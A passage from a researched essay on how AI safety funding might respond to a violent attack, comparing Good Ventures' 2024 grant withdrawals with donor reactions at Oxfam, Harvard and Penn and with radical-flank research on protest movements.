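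Lightcone remained as vocal after losing the grant. In 2025 it built the websites for *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI advances extremely fast, and for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A donor who leaves a group because its ideas are embarrassing also loses any influence over how the group presents them, and the group then depends on people who like those ideas.

### The objections and the replies

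Habryka called the new policy a blacklist of methods, associations and conclusions. He argued that nobody yet understands AI risk well enough to rule out lines of research in advance, and that a funder should judge researchers by their consistency and predictions. A field that avoids embarrassing questions may miss important ones. He thought digital minds research, for example, could affect practical choices about how to control AI systems. He also argued that odd ideas had attracted other donors, including Tallinn and the cryptocurrency founders Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb. Buterin and McCaleb each gave Lightcone $1m in 2023. If Habryka is right, a donor who makes the field more respectable could reduce its total funding.

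Another critic doubted that the exits would protect anyone's reputation, because most of the recent bad press had concerned FTX, billionaires' philanthropy and extinction risk from AI, and Good Ventures was keeping its AI work. Moskovitz agreed that plenty of criticism would continue but replied that he belonged to the "less is less" school of public relations.

The worry about self-censorship applies to groups that kept their money. Because Good Ventures did not say exactly where its limits were, a cautious grantee had to stay well inside them. Suppose a group with a $3m grant is considering a project worth $100,000 to it. If the group sees a 5% chance that the project will cost it the grant, the expected loss is $150,000, so it should drop the project. This can happen without the donor objecting to the project or even knowing about it.

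There is little direct evidence of this, as one would expect if people are keeping quiet. An adviser to wealthy donors has described strategy meetings in which organisations asked what Coefficient would think of an idea. When Habryka reported that Moskovitz's decisions had made people more cautious, Moskovitz accepted this, said he had not intended it and said he would try to reduce it. At least one participant in the argument used an anonymous account and would not name the people who had told them about the policy. Habryka was very blunt, and called the foundation's overall giving harmful, but he had little left to lose by then.

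The simplest defense of the withdrawal is that the money belonged to Moskovitz and Tuna, and nobody else had a right to it. Moskovitz said he was only trying to act on his own values again. Some people who regretted the exits agreed that projects do better with funders who wholeheartedly believe in them. Moskovitz also wanted other donors to take over the work he was leaving, including digital minds research.

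Good Ventures' treatment of its grantees is harder to assess. It notified them before the public announcement, but Berger apologised for the "negative surprise", and one commenter asked whether grantees had enough time to adjust. No exit grant connected with the 2024 decision is publicly known. Lightcone's $370,000 exit grant was part of the earlier withdrawal.

The right to leave also means less in a field that one donor dominates. If there were ten funders of similar size and each refused what made them uncomfortable, most projects could still find one who didn't mind. Habryka complained that Open Philanthropy's staff had discouraged him from building systems to attract other funders. Moskovitz said he was sorry if that had happened and accepted much of the responsibility for the lost time.

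### The search for other funders

Berger wrote in the 2024 announcement that such heavy reliance on one funder was a structural risk, and that Open Philanthropy would speed up its work with other donors. In 2025 it publicly called for more AI safety funders, acknowledging that Good Ventures was not well placed to support some areas and organisations. Open Philanthropy has also told donors that it can typically find them grants two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grant.

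If that estimate is right, $1m from an outside donor could do as much good as $2m to $5m more from Good Ventures. This is presumably in part because outside donors can fund work that Moskovitz and Tuna would rather not, although a policy group may also need money from elsewhere to show its independence. Coefficient is trying to recruit donors, so it has an interest in making the opportunities sound attractive. Even so, the estimate implies that limits on what one foundation would fund were leaving some of the field's best opportunities short of money.

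Good Ventures later relaxed some of the limits. On 1 October 2025 Open Philanthropy said the foundation was again open to funding research on digital minds, and would consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work and a few smaller areas case by case. The limits had therefore affected conventional policy work as well as research on digital minds. The change came less than 16 months after the exits, which is quick for a foundation, but a nonprofit with only a few months' reserves could have run out of money by then.

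Lightcone did not benefit, at least at first. In late 2025 Habryka still believed that Coefficient had "some kind of blacklist" preventing grants to Lightcone. Moskovitz does, however, help fund a project with the Lightcone name, the grant fund Lightcone Commons.

Technical research fared differently. Moskovitz said in 2024 that AI safety deserved more of his foundation's limited attention, and Coefficient's giving to the field kept growing rapidly after the exits. The exits would have had little effect on a university researcher who tested language models.

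### After a violent attack

The 2024 exits show that the field's largest donor will stop funding work it considers valuable, partly because of the burden of being associated with it, even without any violence. An attack by someone who feared AI would sharply increase that burden for a few kinds of grantee, such as protest groups, open forums and writers who warn of extinction. Defending a $500,000 grant to one of them might take more of a foundation's time than defending $50m of laboratory research. Moskovitz's reasoning in 2024 would then favour dropping the small grant, and the Boudin episode gives him reason to doubt that an intermediary would shield him.

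He might also behave quite differently, because the exits happened where his conviction was weak as well as where the burden was high. In the same discussion he said he was anxious about retribution for his political giving, and described this as something he put up with for a cause he believed in. AI safety is one of his strongest commitments, so attacks on it might make him stubborn, especially if they came from politicians he already opposed.

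Cutting more grants at the edge of the field might save Moskovitz little trouble. PauseAI's largest funder is the Future of Life Institute, and Lightcone had already lost its Good Ventures grant. The groups an attacker is most likely to embarrass may have little Good Ventures money left to lose, though a hostile investigator could still find the old grants.

A serious attack could also make it harder for donors to drop the rationalists while still funding AI safety research. Good Ventures could do this in 2024 because few people outside the movement associated the two. If the public came to see the belief that AI might kill everyone as dangerous, dropping a forum would not help much, since many of the researchers hold that belief too. Some of them also publish on the AI Alignment Forum, which Lightcone runs, so a donor who abandoned the forum to protect the research would be taking away one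 of the places where researchers check each other's work.

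## Donors to Oxfam in 2018 and to Harvard and Penn in 2023

Good Ventures is a single foundation, so its exits can't show how thousands of small donors would react to a scandal, or how several rich ones would react to violence. Oxfam GB, a British aid charity, had a great many small donors when a scandal broke in 2018. Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania (Penn) relied on a few very rich supporters for their largest gifts. Both universities lost some of these supporters after the Hamas attack on Israel of 7 October 2023, in a dispute over how their leaders had responded to the attack and to antisemitism on campus.

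### Oxfam's small donors

In February 2018 The Times alleged that Oxfam staff sent to Haiti after the 2010 earthquake had paid local women for sex. Oxfam's chief executive, Mark Goldring, and his deputy, Penny Lawrence, resigned in the ensuing scandal, according to Global Citizen. The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, opened an inquiry that February. In June 2019 it found that Oxfam had not properly checked whether some of the victims were children, had not reported allegations of child abuse by its staff, and appeared to have treated senior staff more leniently than junior ones.

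Much of the criticism concerned how Oxfam's managers responded to the misconduct. They had told the regulator about Haiti in 2011 but left out important details, according to Civil Society's *Charity Commission publishes highly critical report about culture and safeguarding at Oxfam* (2019). The regulator gave Oxfam an official warning that stays on Oxfam's public record.

About 7,000 regular givers cancelled their direct debits in the weeks after the disclosures. Civil Society reported that regular giving fell 10%, from £52.2m in the year to March 2018 to £47m in the year after. The cancellations can't account for most of this drop. Each of the 7,000 would have had to give more than £60 a month to make up the full £5.2m. If they each gave £10 a month, their cancellations would account for about £840,000.

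Oxfam must have lost the rest of the money in less visible ways. Every charity loses some regular givers each year and has to recruit others to replace them. Oxfam may have lost more donors later in the year, recruited fewer, or both. It has said that nobody can tell how many supporters it lost because of Haiti, since regular giving fluctuates from year to year. This suggests that counting only the donors who announce their departure after an attack would badly understate AI safety's loss.

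Other parts of Oxfam's income are harder to interpret. Its total income reached a record £427m in the year to March 2018, although donations and legacies fell by £15m, according to Civil Society (2019). The scandal broke only about seven weeks before that year ended, so most of the £15m fall probably had other causes. Exceptionally large legacies offset some of the lost income the next year, but the donors who left them had died and could not withdraw their gifts in response to the scandal.

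Oxfam's total income fell by £67m in 2019–20. Civil Society's *Oxfam sees income fall by £67m* reports that regular giving fell again, to £44.3m, and that public donations, appeals and events brought in £18.8m, £6.3m less than the year before. In its accounts, Oxfam blamed the decline in regular giving on younger people's lack of interest in it, a problem for the whole sector. By then regular giving was 15% below its level before the scandal, though some of that decline would presumably have happened anyway.

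### Oxfam's government funders

Oxfam's largest funders reacted faster. In February 2018 Oxfam agreed to stop bidding for new British government money until the Department for International Development was satisfied with its standards (DFID, 2019). Goldring wrote that many institutional donors had frozen existing or new funding.

Even so, a large part of the loss came more than a year after Oxfam had stopped bidding. Income from governments and other institutions fell by £17.4m, to £168.5m, in 2019–20. Oxfam attributed the fall partly to its decision to stop bidding and partly to Brexit, which had made it harder to apply for European Union funds. Such a delay would be expected when a funder honours its current grants but signs no new ones.

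Oxfam told its staff in June 2018 that it needed to save £16m and would have to cut jobs. It restructured again in 2020, and Oxfam GB's *Oxfam helped over 11 million people despite challenging financial year* attributes this to both the fall in income and the pandemic. The pandemic also makes it hard to put a date on Oxfam's recovery. Income fell by a further £32m in the year to March 2021, to about £344m, but Ainsworth (2022), in *Oxfam GB sees income fall for second straight year*, attributes this largely to the pandemic. The number of people in Britain who made a regular or single gift was 352,000 that year, 390,000 the next and 369,000 the year after, which looks more like a plateau than a recovery.

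The regulator ended its special supervision of Oxfam in early 2021, after the charity had worked through 100 required actions and recommendations. The government let Oxfam bid for money again that March, three years after the scandal began, but suspended it again within weeks over new allegations in the Democratic Republic of Congo. This suggests that an organisation that has lost a large funder's trust can lose it a second time much more easily.

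Most AI safety groups would have no tie to an attacker, so it matters whether Oxfam's scandal also hurt innocent charities. Save the Children also stopped bidding for British government money in 2018, but it had its own scandal, over senior executives' treatment of female staff, so its case does not show whether stigma spread from Oxfam. Global Citizen thought the Haiti affair had significantly damaged public trust in charities generally, but the Charity Commission's surveys show a smaller effect. The public's average trust in charities fell from 5.7 out of 10 in 2016 to 5.5 in 2018, then rose to 6.2 by 2020. The surveys measured trust rather than donations, but they give little reason to think that donors abandoned charities as a group.

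### The withdrawals from Harvard and Penn

The dispute at Harvard began within hours of the Hamas attack, when more than 30 student groups signed a statement that held Israel entirely responsible for the violence. The students had harmed nobody, and their statement did not praise the attackers, but many readers thought it excused them. Harvard's leaders first responded two days after the attack, in a statement that did not condemn Hamas or mention the students. Claudine Gay, the university's president, condemned the attack the next day, but her critics thought this was too late.

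An AI safety centre might face something similar. An attacker with no connection to the university could hurt someone, a few students could write something that seems to justify it, and donors could judge the institution by how its leaders respond. At Penn, the dispute began before Hamas's attack. Some donors had objected in September to a Palestinian literature festival on campus whose speakers, they said, included antisemites. The president, Liz Magill, condemned the attack within days, but those donors were already angry with her.

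Several of the largest donors explained publicly what they were doing and what would change their minds.

| Donor | University | Action | Stated terms for giving again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wexner Foundation | Harvard | Ended its partnership, October 2023 | None |
| Len Blavatnik | Harvard | Paused his foundation's gifts, December 2023 | Action against antisemitism |
| Ken Griffin | Harvard | Said in January 2024 that he had stopped giving | A return to educating future leaders |
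| Jon Huntsman | Penn | Ended his family foundation's gifts, October 2023 | None |
| Marc Rowan | Penn | Urged donors to send $1 instead of their usual gifts, October 2023 | Resignation of the president and the board's chair |
| Ross Stevens | Penn | Threatened to take back shares worth about $100m, December 2023 | A new president |

Stevens came closest to the reasoning that the argument about AI safety depends on. The shares were in his own firm, and he told its staff that he wanted to prevent further damage to its reputation from its tie to Penn. The other donors mostly spoke of anger or principle, not embarrassment. An angry donor may return when the institution changes, but one who fears for a firm's reputation also has to wait for other people's opinions to change.

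Magill resigned on 9 December 2023, and the chair of Penn's board left the same day. Gay resigned on 2 January 2024. Donors had pressed for both presidents to go, but both had also testified badly before Congress, and Gay faced allegations of plagiarism. It is therefore uncertain how much the donors' pressure contributed to the resignations.

### Conscience or punishment

The donors argued that the universities had quickly denounced other wrongs, such as the murder of George Floyd and the invasion of Ukraine, so their hesitation over murdered Israelis was a choice. On this view, the donors objected to the leaders' judgement, not to the students' right to speak. They could add that nobody owes a university a gift. A donor who believes an institution tolerates support for murder has a good reason to stop giving to it.

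Many academics replied that donors were using money to punish lawful speech and to choose who ran the university. Penn's chapter of the American Association of University Professors accused wealthy trustees of trying to take control of academic decisions. Harvard and Penn are private, so the First Amendment doesn't bind them, but both promise freedom of expression in their own rules. A president who must disown every offensive student statement within a day to keep a donor will soon have reason to discourage students from making statements at all.

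Both arguments seem right, but about different things. Huntsman was free to stop his foundation's donations to Penn. Rowan's campaign was harder to reconcile with academic freedom, because he asked other donors to withhold money until particular people lost their jobs. An AI safety donor could do either after an attack. If the donor quietly declined to renew a grant, one centre would lose that money, while a public campaign might also make other donors afraid to give.

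### Harvard's gifts by year

Harvard publishes separate figures for current-use gifts, which it can spend at once, and endowment gifts, which it invests permanently, spending only part of the return. Its financial year ends on 30 June, so the 2024 figures are the first to cover the dispute.

| Year to June | Gifts for current use | Gifts to endowment |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $486m | $561m |
| 2024 | $528m | $368m |
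| 2025 | $629m | $364m |
| 2026 | $684m | Perhaps $510m |

The 2024 and 2025 figures come from Harvard University's *Financial Report Fiscal Year 2025* (2025). The last endowment figure is an estimate based on the more than $1.5bn in gifts of all kinds that Harvard received in 2026. It assumes that the smaller categories, such as research grants from foundations, brought in the same amount as in 2025.

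Gifts to Harvard's endowment fell by a third in the year of the dispute, while gifts for current use rose by 9%. Lee and Mete (2024), in *Donations to Harvard's Endowment Drop by More Than $150 Million*, put the combined fall at $151m, or 14%, and called it one of the steepest in a decade. Fortune (2024) looked at total fundraising of over $1bn and concluded that fears about deterred donors had proved "largely unfounded".

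Fortune's reading is weak because Harvard described the current-use gifts of 2024 as "primarily payments on prior pledges", which means many donors had committed the money before October 2023. Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Fiscal Year 2024 Finances* (2025) also cites a fall in the amount donors had promised for current use but not yet paid, from $953m to $885m over the year. Donors were paying off old promises faster than they were making new ones. The outstanding amount fell again to $869m in 2025 and rose to $948m in 2026, so it took about three years to return nearly to its earlier level.

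It is less clear how much of the fall in endowment gifts came from the dispute. Donors often hold back when a president leaves, whatever the reason. The year before the dispute may also have been unusually good, since Griffin announced a $300m gift in April 2023. A university that receives a gift of that size will probably report a fall the next year even if its donors are content. But Axios' *Harvard posts biggest operating loss in 14 years as Trump cuts bite* (2025) attributes the fall to donors' dissatisfaction over campus protests, and endowment gifts stayed just as low in 2025. In the autumn of 2024, Alan Garber, who succeeded Gay, had called some of the new commitments disappointing.

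The loss did Harvard little immediate harm. Harvard spends roughly 4.5% of its endowment each year, so a $193m shortfall in endowment gifts costs it about $9m a year, compared with revenue of $6.5bn. An AI safety nonprofit that spends its grants as they arrive would lose the whole sum at once. It also has no investments to draw on for the three years Harvard's donors took to return.

### Donors who gave more

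Some people gave to Harvard because of a later political fight. In April 2025 the Trump administration set conditions on the university's federal funding, Harvard publicly refused them, and online gifts surged that month (Blonigen, 2026, *Harvard Current-Use Gifts Rise 9 Percent to Record $684 Million*). Unrestricted current-use gifts rose by nearly 54% in the 2025 financial year, to almost $203m, then fell by 21% the next year, to just over $160m. About two-fifths of the increase therefore lasted, though a good stock market may have helped.

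Harvard's new donors, who admired its defiance, gave money for immediate use, often online, while endowment gifts remained a third below their 2023 level. After an attack, AI safety could similarly receive a rush of small gifts from people who want to defend peaceful campaigners, but fewer of the large commitments that pay for laboratories. However, a killing would give supporters no disliked president to rally against, as was also the case in the campaign against effective altruism.

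### Experiments on nonprofit scandals

*Nonprofit scandals* (Chapman, Hornsey and colleagues, 2023) systematically reviews research on how people respond to misconduct at charities. One of the field's better-known ideas is moral disillusionment, in which people feel more betrayed when a charity behaves badly because they expect charities to be good. *Comparing the Effectiveness of Post-Scandal Apologies From Nonprofit and Commercial Organizations* (Chapman, Hornsey and colleagues, 2022) describes a double standard, in which the public penalises nonprofits more harshly than companies for the same offence.

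If that applies to AI safety, a nonprofit whose member attacked someone would suffer more than an AI company whose employee did the same. The difference might be even larger because the nonprofit's purpose is to prevent harm. But these experiments mostly measure how much people trust an organisation after reading about its misconduct, and people who rate a charity lower may still keep donating to it. Oxfam's regular giving fell by 10% in the first year, and Harvard's endowment gifts fell by 34%. Neither figure isolates the effect of scandal, so it is better to treat both as rough upper limits for the first year than as estimates.

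Donors also differ in how they reason about a scandal. ERNOP (2026), a European network of philanthropy researchers, summarises a survey of 415 German volunteers that distinguished three responses. Some people rationalise, telling themselves the offence wasn't so bad. Some decouple, condemning the offence but judging the organisation's work separately. Others couple the two and judge the whole organisation by the offence. The survey concerned volunteers, but the distinction fits donors well. A funder of technical research could easily decouple it from a stranger's attack in San Francisco, because the attack doesn't affect how well a test of a language model works. A campaign about extinction would be harder to decouple from an attacker who quoted it.

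The leaders' response seems to matter, though neither case lets us measure how much. Early in the scandal, Goldring asked in a newspaper interview whether Oxfam's critics thought it had murdered babies in their cots, and he had to apologise to Parliament for this. Harvard's new president spent much of 2024 trying to win donors back, and one person familiar with its fundraising told Lee and Mete that June had been a strong month. But endowment gifts did not rise the following year, so a new leader and a calmer campus were not enough to restore them quickly.

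### Small donors, large donors and AI safety

The earlier calculation about common shocks assumed that bad news reaching all of a charity's donors would drive every one of them away. Oxfam's donors all heard the same bad news in the same week, but only a small fraction left at once. The 7,000 who cancelled equal about 2% of the number who gave to Oxfam three years later. Having many donors therefore protects a charity better than that calculation suggested.

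The way donors paid probably explains part of the difference. A direct debit continues until the donor cancels it, so a mildly disgusted supporter who does nothing keeps giving. A rich graduate has to decide to make a new gift to an endowment, and the university gets no money if the graduate does nothing. The same degree of disapproval could therefore cost Harvard much more than Oxfam.

AI safety's donors are in a position more like that of Harvard's. Coefficient decides on its grants one at a time, and Anthropic's employees can leave their shares in donor-advised funds for years without making any grants. A grantee could partly protect itself by asking for a multi-year grant before anything goes wrong. Existing pledges sustained Harvard's current-use gifts in 2024, and Oxfam's institutional income fell furthest well after it had stopped bidding.

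The same delay makes AI safety's rising income in 2026 less reassuring. Even if donors had begun to refuse new commitments after the attack on Altman's home, money they had already promised could keep the totals growing into 2027. The number and size of new multi-year grants would show a change of mind sooner.

An angry donor would also have trouble finding anyone in AI safety who could meet their demands. Rowan could demand that Penn's president resign, and Blavatnik could ask Harvard to act against antisemitism, because each university had leaders who could comply. Nobody is in charge of AI safety as a whole, so a centre's director can condemn an attack within the hour and still have no power over the protest group whose forum the attacker used.

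## Money for civil rights organisations, 1957–1970

The American civil rights movement is the best-known example of a movement that raised more money while its radicals were becoming more militant. Its income from outside donors rose steeply in the 1960s, while some of its activists gave up on nonviolence and riots broke out in many cities. The sociologist Herbert Haines, who coined the term "radical flank effect" according to Waging Nonviolence (2022), argued that the militants had helped to cause the rise. If he was right, and the same thing happened in AI safety, an attack might bring peaceful groups more money than it cost them.

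### Haines's seven organisations

Haines published his study in the journal *Social Problems* in 1984 and expanded it into a book, *Black Radicals and the Civil Rights Mainstream*, in 1988. He used donations to measure how outsiders judged the moderates. As the radicals became more prominent, moderate groups should have lost income if the radicals caused a backlash against the whole movement, and gained income if the radicals made the moderates look like the better choice.

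He ranked seven organisations from moderate to radical. The National Urban League, which helped Black people in cities find work and housing, was the most moderate. The NAACP, which lobbied and brought lawsuits, was second. The Legal Defense and Educational Fund, which had begun as the NAACP's legal arm, was third, and the Southern Regional Council, a research body in Atlanta, was fourth. Martin Luther King's Southern Christian Leadership Conference was fifth. The Congress of Racial Equality (CORE) and the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC), whose members risked their lives in sit-ins and voter drives across the South, were the most radical.

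Haines tried to work out how much outside money each organisation received in each year from 1952 to 1970. He counted gifts and grants from individuals, churches, unions, foundations, companies, social clubs and government. The records were poor. Morgan (1990), reviewing the book in *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions*, points out that 46% of this income was estimated or missing, and that Haines needed three pages of footnotes to explain the gaps.

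He found that the moderate groups' outside income generally rose from 1957 and that the movement's total rose dramatically in the 1960s. After 1965, however, SNCC and CORE received less. Both had begun with nonviolence as a principle, but by the mid-1960s many of their southern activists carried guns. In 1966 they took up the slogan "Black Power", and many white liberals who had funded their earlier work stopped giving, so militancy cost the two groups money even if it helped the moderate ones.

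The National Urban League seems to have gained by far the most. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Organizational Issues* (2014), a set of lecture slides, charts Haines's figures for all seven groups on a scale that runs to $16m a year. A second chart leaves out the league, and its scale stops at $3.5m. The league's best year must therefore have brought in several times as much as any other group's. A rise in the movement's total could largely reflect the league's gains, and the league had good relations with business and government for reasons specific to it.

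Haines linked the money to militancy mainly through timing, and the missing data weaken that link most. Estimating missing figures from the years on either side produces a smooth line, which can't show whether donations jumped after a particular riot. Morgan also complains that Haines credits the Black Muslims and the Black Panthers with making moderates more acceptable but leaves both out of his income figures.

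The meaning of "militancy" also changed over the period. Until about 1965 the radical groups mostly broke segregation laws peacefully, and those hurt were usually the protesters. The riots in Watts, Newark and Detroit came between 1965 and 1967. Only these later years resemble the situation that worries people in AI safety, and only loosely, because a riot by thousands of residents is not much like one man's attempt to kill an executive.

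### Other reasons for the rise

Donors might have increased their giving even without a radical flank. In 1963 Americans saw photographs of police dogs attacking demonstrators in Birmingham, Alabama, and in 1965 they watched state troopers beat marchers at Selma. People who sent the NAACP cheques in those weeks were probably reacting to violence against peaceful protesters.

Haines's secondary evidence, on legislation, has the same problem. He argued that Congress passed laws such as the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Voting Rights Act of 1965 because officials faced with a racial crisis preferred the moderates' demands to the radicals'. Congress had certainly changed since 1959, when, according to NCRP's *Freedom Funders and the Civil Rights Movement* (2023), there was no sign that it would pass a strong civil rights law, since southern senators could block one. But President Johnson signed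 the Voting Rights Act five days before the Watts riot began. Mass nonviolent protest explains these laws at least as well as fear of Black Power does.

Federal spending is another possible cause. Jacobin's *How Local Civil Rights Protests Produced an Increase in War on Poverty* (2020) reports three social scientists' finding that counties with an active civil rights movement received almost 50% more money from the War on Poverty, Johnson's antipoverty programme, than counties without one. Haines counted government money as outside income, so if the federal government paid moderate groups to run job training because it had a new antipoverty budget, their outside income would have risen whether or not radicals frightened anyone. The economy was also booming, so a fair test would compare the seven groups with other liberal charities that had no radical flank.

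Cause and effect could also run the other way. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) point out in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* that a group may turn to radical tactics because a moderate rival is getting all the attention. If so, the NAACP's success would help explain SNCC's militancy.

Haines may still be right. His figures make it hard to argue that riots and Black Power ruined the moderates financially, as many people had expected, but they are much weaker evidence that the moderates would have raised less in a calmer decade.

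### Foundations and the law of 1969

In 1986, J. Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert used newspaper reports of protests and funding data to examine whether foundations had started the movement or tamed it. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison slides, they found that protest came before the outside money. Funders then favoured moderate organisations with professional staff, especially after the mid-1960s, and gave less once disruption had died down after 1973. Some foundations knowingly supported militant groups, apparently because they wanted those groups to succeed.

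This pattern fits Haines's account, but it also suggests that foundations may have been giving money to prevent unrest, a motive that has little to do with moderates looking reasonable. Ferguson's *Top Down* recounts that McGeorge Bundy, the Ford Foundation's new president, made his first major policy statement in a speech to the National Urban League in August 1966, a year after Watts. The radical writer Robert Allen, quoted in Black Agenda Report, charged that Ford hoped to control the movement and so "forestall future urban rebellions". Allen was hostile to Ford, but a foundation officer could have described the same aim more politely as giving people a lawful way to improve their lives.

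If donors gave because they feared more riots, AI safety can expect a smaller increase in donations after an attack. The Urban League could plausibly claim that jobs would make riots less likely, but a laboratory that tests language models can't promise that its research will stop the next attacker. A campaign group could make a better case, since it offers frightened people something peaceful to do, but donors would also be most nervous about this sort of group after an attack.

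Money of this kind can also change what a group does. In *The Price of Civil Rights* (2019), Megan Ming Francis examines an earlier example, in which the NAACP shifted its agenda under the influence of its biggest funder, the Garland Fund. The Forge, a magazine for organisers, says this shift eventually led to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 ruling against segregated schools. The result was good, but the funder had partly chosen the direction. If the AI safety field grew richer after an attack, its new donors might strongly prefer whatever work sounded least alarming.

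Ford's grants also got the foundation into trouble with Congress. In 1967 Ford funded CORE's Cleveland chapter, partly to register voters, and that November the city elected Carl Stokes, the first Black mayor of a major American city. After Robert Kennedy's assassination in 1968, Ford gave fellowships to several of his aides. Critics thought a tax-exempt foundation was meddling in politics. Many members of Congress already objected that rich families were using foundations to avoid tax and keep control of their companies.

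The Tax Reform Act of 1969 taxed foundations' investment income and penalised them for spending money on lobbying or on influencing elections. They could still fund voter registration drives, but only those run by nonpartisan groups that worked in at least five states and got no more than a quarter of their support from any one foundation.

A limit like that would be severe in a field that relies on a few large donors. Suppose a group gets $2m a year from one foundation and $1m from everybody else. Under a 25% limit, the foundation could give only about $333,000, and the group's budget would fall from $3m to $1.33m even though no donor had lost interest. Haines's data stop in 1970, just as the law was taking effect, so they show the rise in donations but miss most of its political consequences. The same could happen in AI safety, given the Trump administration's measures against funders of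 political violence. Donors might give more after an attack, and the government might then make it harder for them to give.

### What experiments have found

Experiments can separate the effect of a radical group from the effects of other events in the same decade. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg first tested violence against people, asking 800 Americans to read one of four partly invented news reports about a clash between white nationalists and anti-racist counter-protesters. In one report neither side was violent, and in the others one or both sides were. The violent passages described counter-protesters punching and kicking a man on the ground and using pepper spray.

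When only the anti-racists were violent, readers thought them less reasonable, identified with them less and supported them less, and became more supportive of the white nationalists, according to Stanford News' *Violence by protesters can lead the public to support them less* (2018). An attack on an AI executive might likewise win sympathy for his company. Violence by the white nationalists lost them almost no support because readers' opinion of them was already so low, so a respectable cause has more support to lose through violence than a despised one.

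That experiment measured support for the violent group itself. In 2022 the same researchers studied what happens to support for a peaceful group in the same movement. Participants read about one organisation and then about a moderate one. The researchers varied the first organisation's aims and tactics but described the moderate one identically to everyone. *The Radical Flank* (Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, 2024) used a similar design and measured people's willingness to join a protest or donate. The table gives average support for the moderate group when the other group was peaceful and when it was radical.

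| Experiment | People | What the radical group did | Support beside a peaceful group | Support beside a radical group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simpson and colleagues, animal rights | 1,116 | Blocked traffic, threw blood and entrails on trucks, sometimes advocated violence | 5.01 out of 7 | 5.25 |
| Simpson and colleagues, climate | 1,656 | Damaged property, threw stones and bottles at employees' cars | 69.3 out of 100 | 73.2 |
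| Dasch and colleagues, university catering, UK | 485 | Harassed people verbally and physically, injured a security guard | 3.36 out of 7 | 4.12 |
| Dasch and colleagues, fracking, US | 455 | Rioted, vandalised the mayor's house, destroyed company property | 3.56 out of 7 | 3.83 (could be chance) |

The moderates did better in every row. In the climate experiment, participants who had read about stone-throwers saw the moderate group's tactics as less radical and felt more in common with its members, which seems to be why they supported the group more. Republicans and Democrats reacted alike. A radical flank's tactics affected support for the moderates, while its aims made almost no difference.

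The gains in the first two rows are small, about a seventh of a standard deviation. Their effect on donations depends on who changed their minds, which the averages don't show. Suppose attitudes follow a normal distribution and only the keenest 1% of people ever donate. If everyone became a seventh of a standard deviation keener, about 1.4% would be keen enough to donate, and the number of donors would rise by more than 40%. If only lukewarm people changed their minds, there would be no new donors.

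Sympathisers matter most here, since AI safety's donors are mostly people who already worry about AI. The British sample, nearly all of whom cared about the environment, showed the largest gain. In the American study, participants who strongly sympathised with environmental causes supported the moderates about half a point more when the other group was violent, while unsympathetic participants' support did not change. But the difference between sympathetic and unsympathetic participants' responses was small enough to be due to chance.

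In the American study, support for the violent group was lower when the other group was peaceful (1.91) than when it was also violent (2.70). SNCC and CORE may have been at a similar disadvantage after 1965, because donors who wanted a calmer alternative could give to the NAACP or the Urban League.

None of the experiments described here involved an attempted killing. The closest involved a guard injured at a demonstration. No one asked a foundation to risk $5m, either. People who say on a seven-point scale that they might donate don't have to give any money or face criticism at a board meeting.

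### Evidence outside the experiments, and evidence against

In November 2022 the British group Just Stop Oil spent a week disrupting the M25, London's orbital motorway. For *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (2024), Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,415 people before and after the protest. Within about two weeks, people who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also came to identify more with Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, and to support it more.

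This is better evidence than an invented news story, because people encountered the protest in ordinary life. It still can't rule out other causes. The annual UN climate summit was taking place that month, and people who followed the news closely would have heard more about both the protest and the summit. Blocking a motorway is also a nuisance, far less serious than throwing a firebomb at a house.

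Other researchers have found no benefit from extreme tactics. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports experiments in which more extreme protests caused larger drops in support for the activists, willingness to join the climate movement and support for policies such as a carbon tax. The protests did not increase support for a more moderate group. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements* describes three earlier experiments, on animal rights, Black Lives Matter and anti-Trump protests, in which extreme tactics reduced support for the cause itself.

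Recent work hasn't settled the matter. In 2025, Nylund and colleagues reported two studies, of 178 Australian students and 511 British adults, in which participants disliked climate activists who blockaded and defaced property. According to Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025), the researchers found no evidence of harm to the wider movement. Testori (2026), in *Do Words Matter*, still calls the effectiveness of such tactics uncertain.

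Voters may react worse than donors. Dasch and colleagues cite Omar Wasow's research on the 1960s, which found that violent protests pushed white voters towards the Republicans and moved public debate from civil rights to social control. So the riots that Haines thought had helped the moderates' finances may have hurt them at elections. An AI safety policy group could likewise find that its budget grows while fewer legislators are willing to meet its staff.

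The strength of the radical group might also matter. *Strength in Weakness*, a conference paper, argues that weak radical flanks make moderates look reasonable, while strong ones damage the whole movement's credibility and make it hard for moderates to deny any connection. A lone attacker with no organisation would be about as weak as a flank can be, so this argument is hopeful for AI safety. However, it concerns organised groups, and the examples in the paper's summary, such as Hamas and the Industrial Workers of the World, are very different from one man acting alone.

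### Telling moderates from radicals

All of these favourable results depend on people being able to tell the moderate group from the radical one. This was easy in the experiments because each group had its own name and description, and the American fracking story even described the movement's split over tactics. Simpson and colleagues warn that the benefit could shrink or reverse if opponents persuade the public that the two groups are one. Their participants also read about both groups within a few minutes, which probably sharpened the contrast. A donor who next looks at a moderate group months after an attack may remember only that the group and the attackers shared a concern.

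The NAACP and SNCC had different leaders, offices and bank accounts, and they argued in public, which helped civil rights donors tell them apart. When SNCC took up Black Power in 1966, the NAACP's head, Roy Wilkins, denounced the slogan, and a nervous donor could switch from funding SNCC to funding the NAACP.

Donors have less to distinguish AI safety groups by than they had with civil rights organisations. A protest group and a research institute may share a funder, a forum and several former employees, and both may say that AI could kill everyone. The experiments suggest that shared beliefs needn't matter much if the groups' tactics are clearly different, and the peaceful AI groups disowned the April 2026 attack immediately. But the critics who blamed "doomers" for the attack made the connection that Simpson and colleagues warn about.

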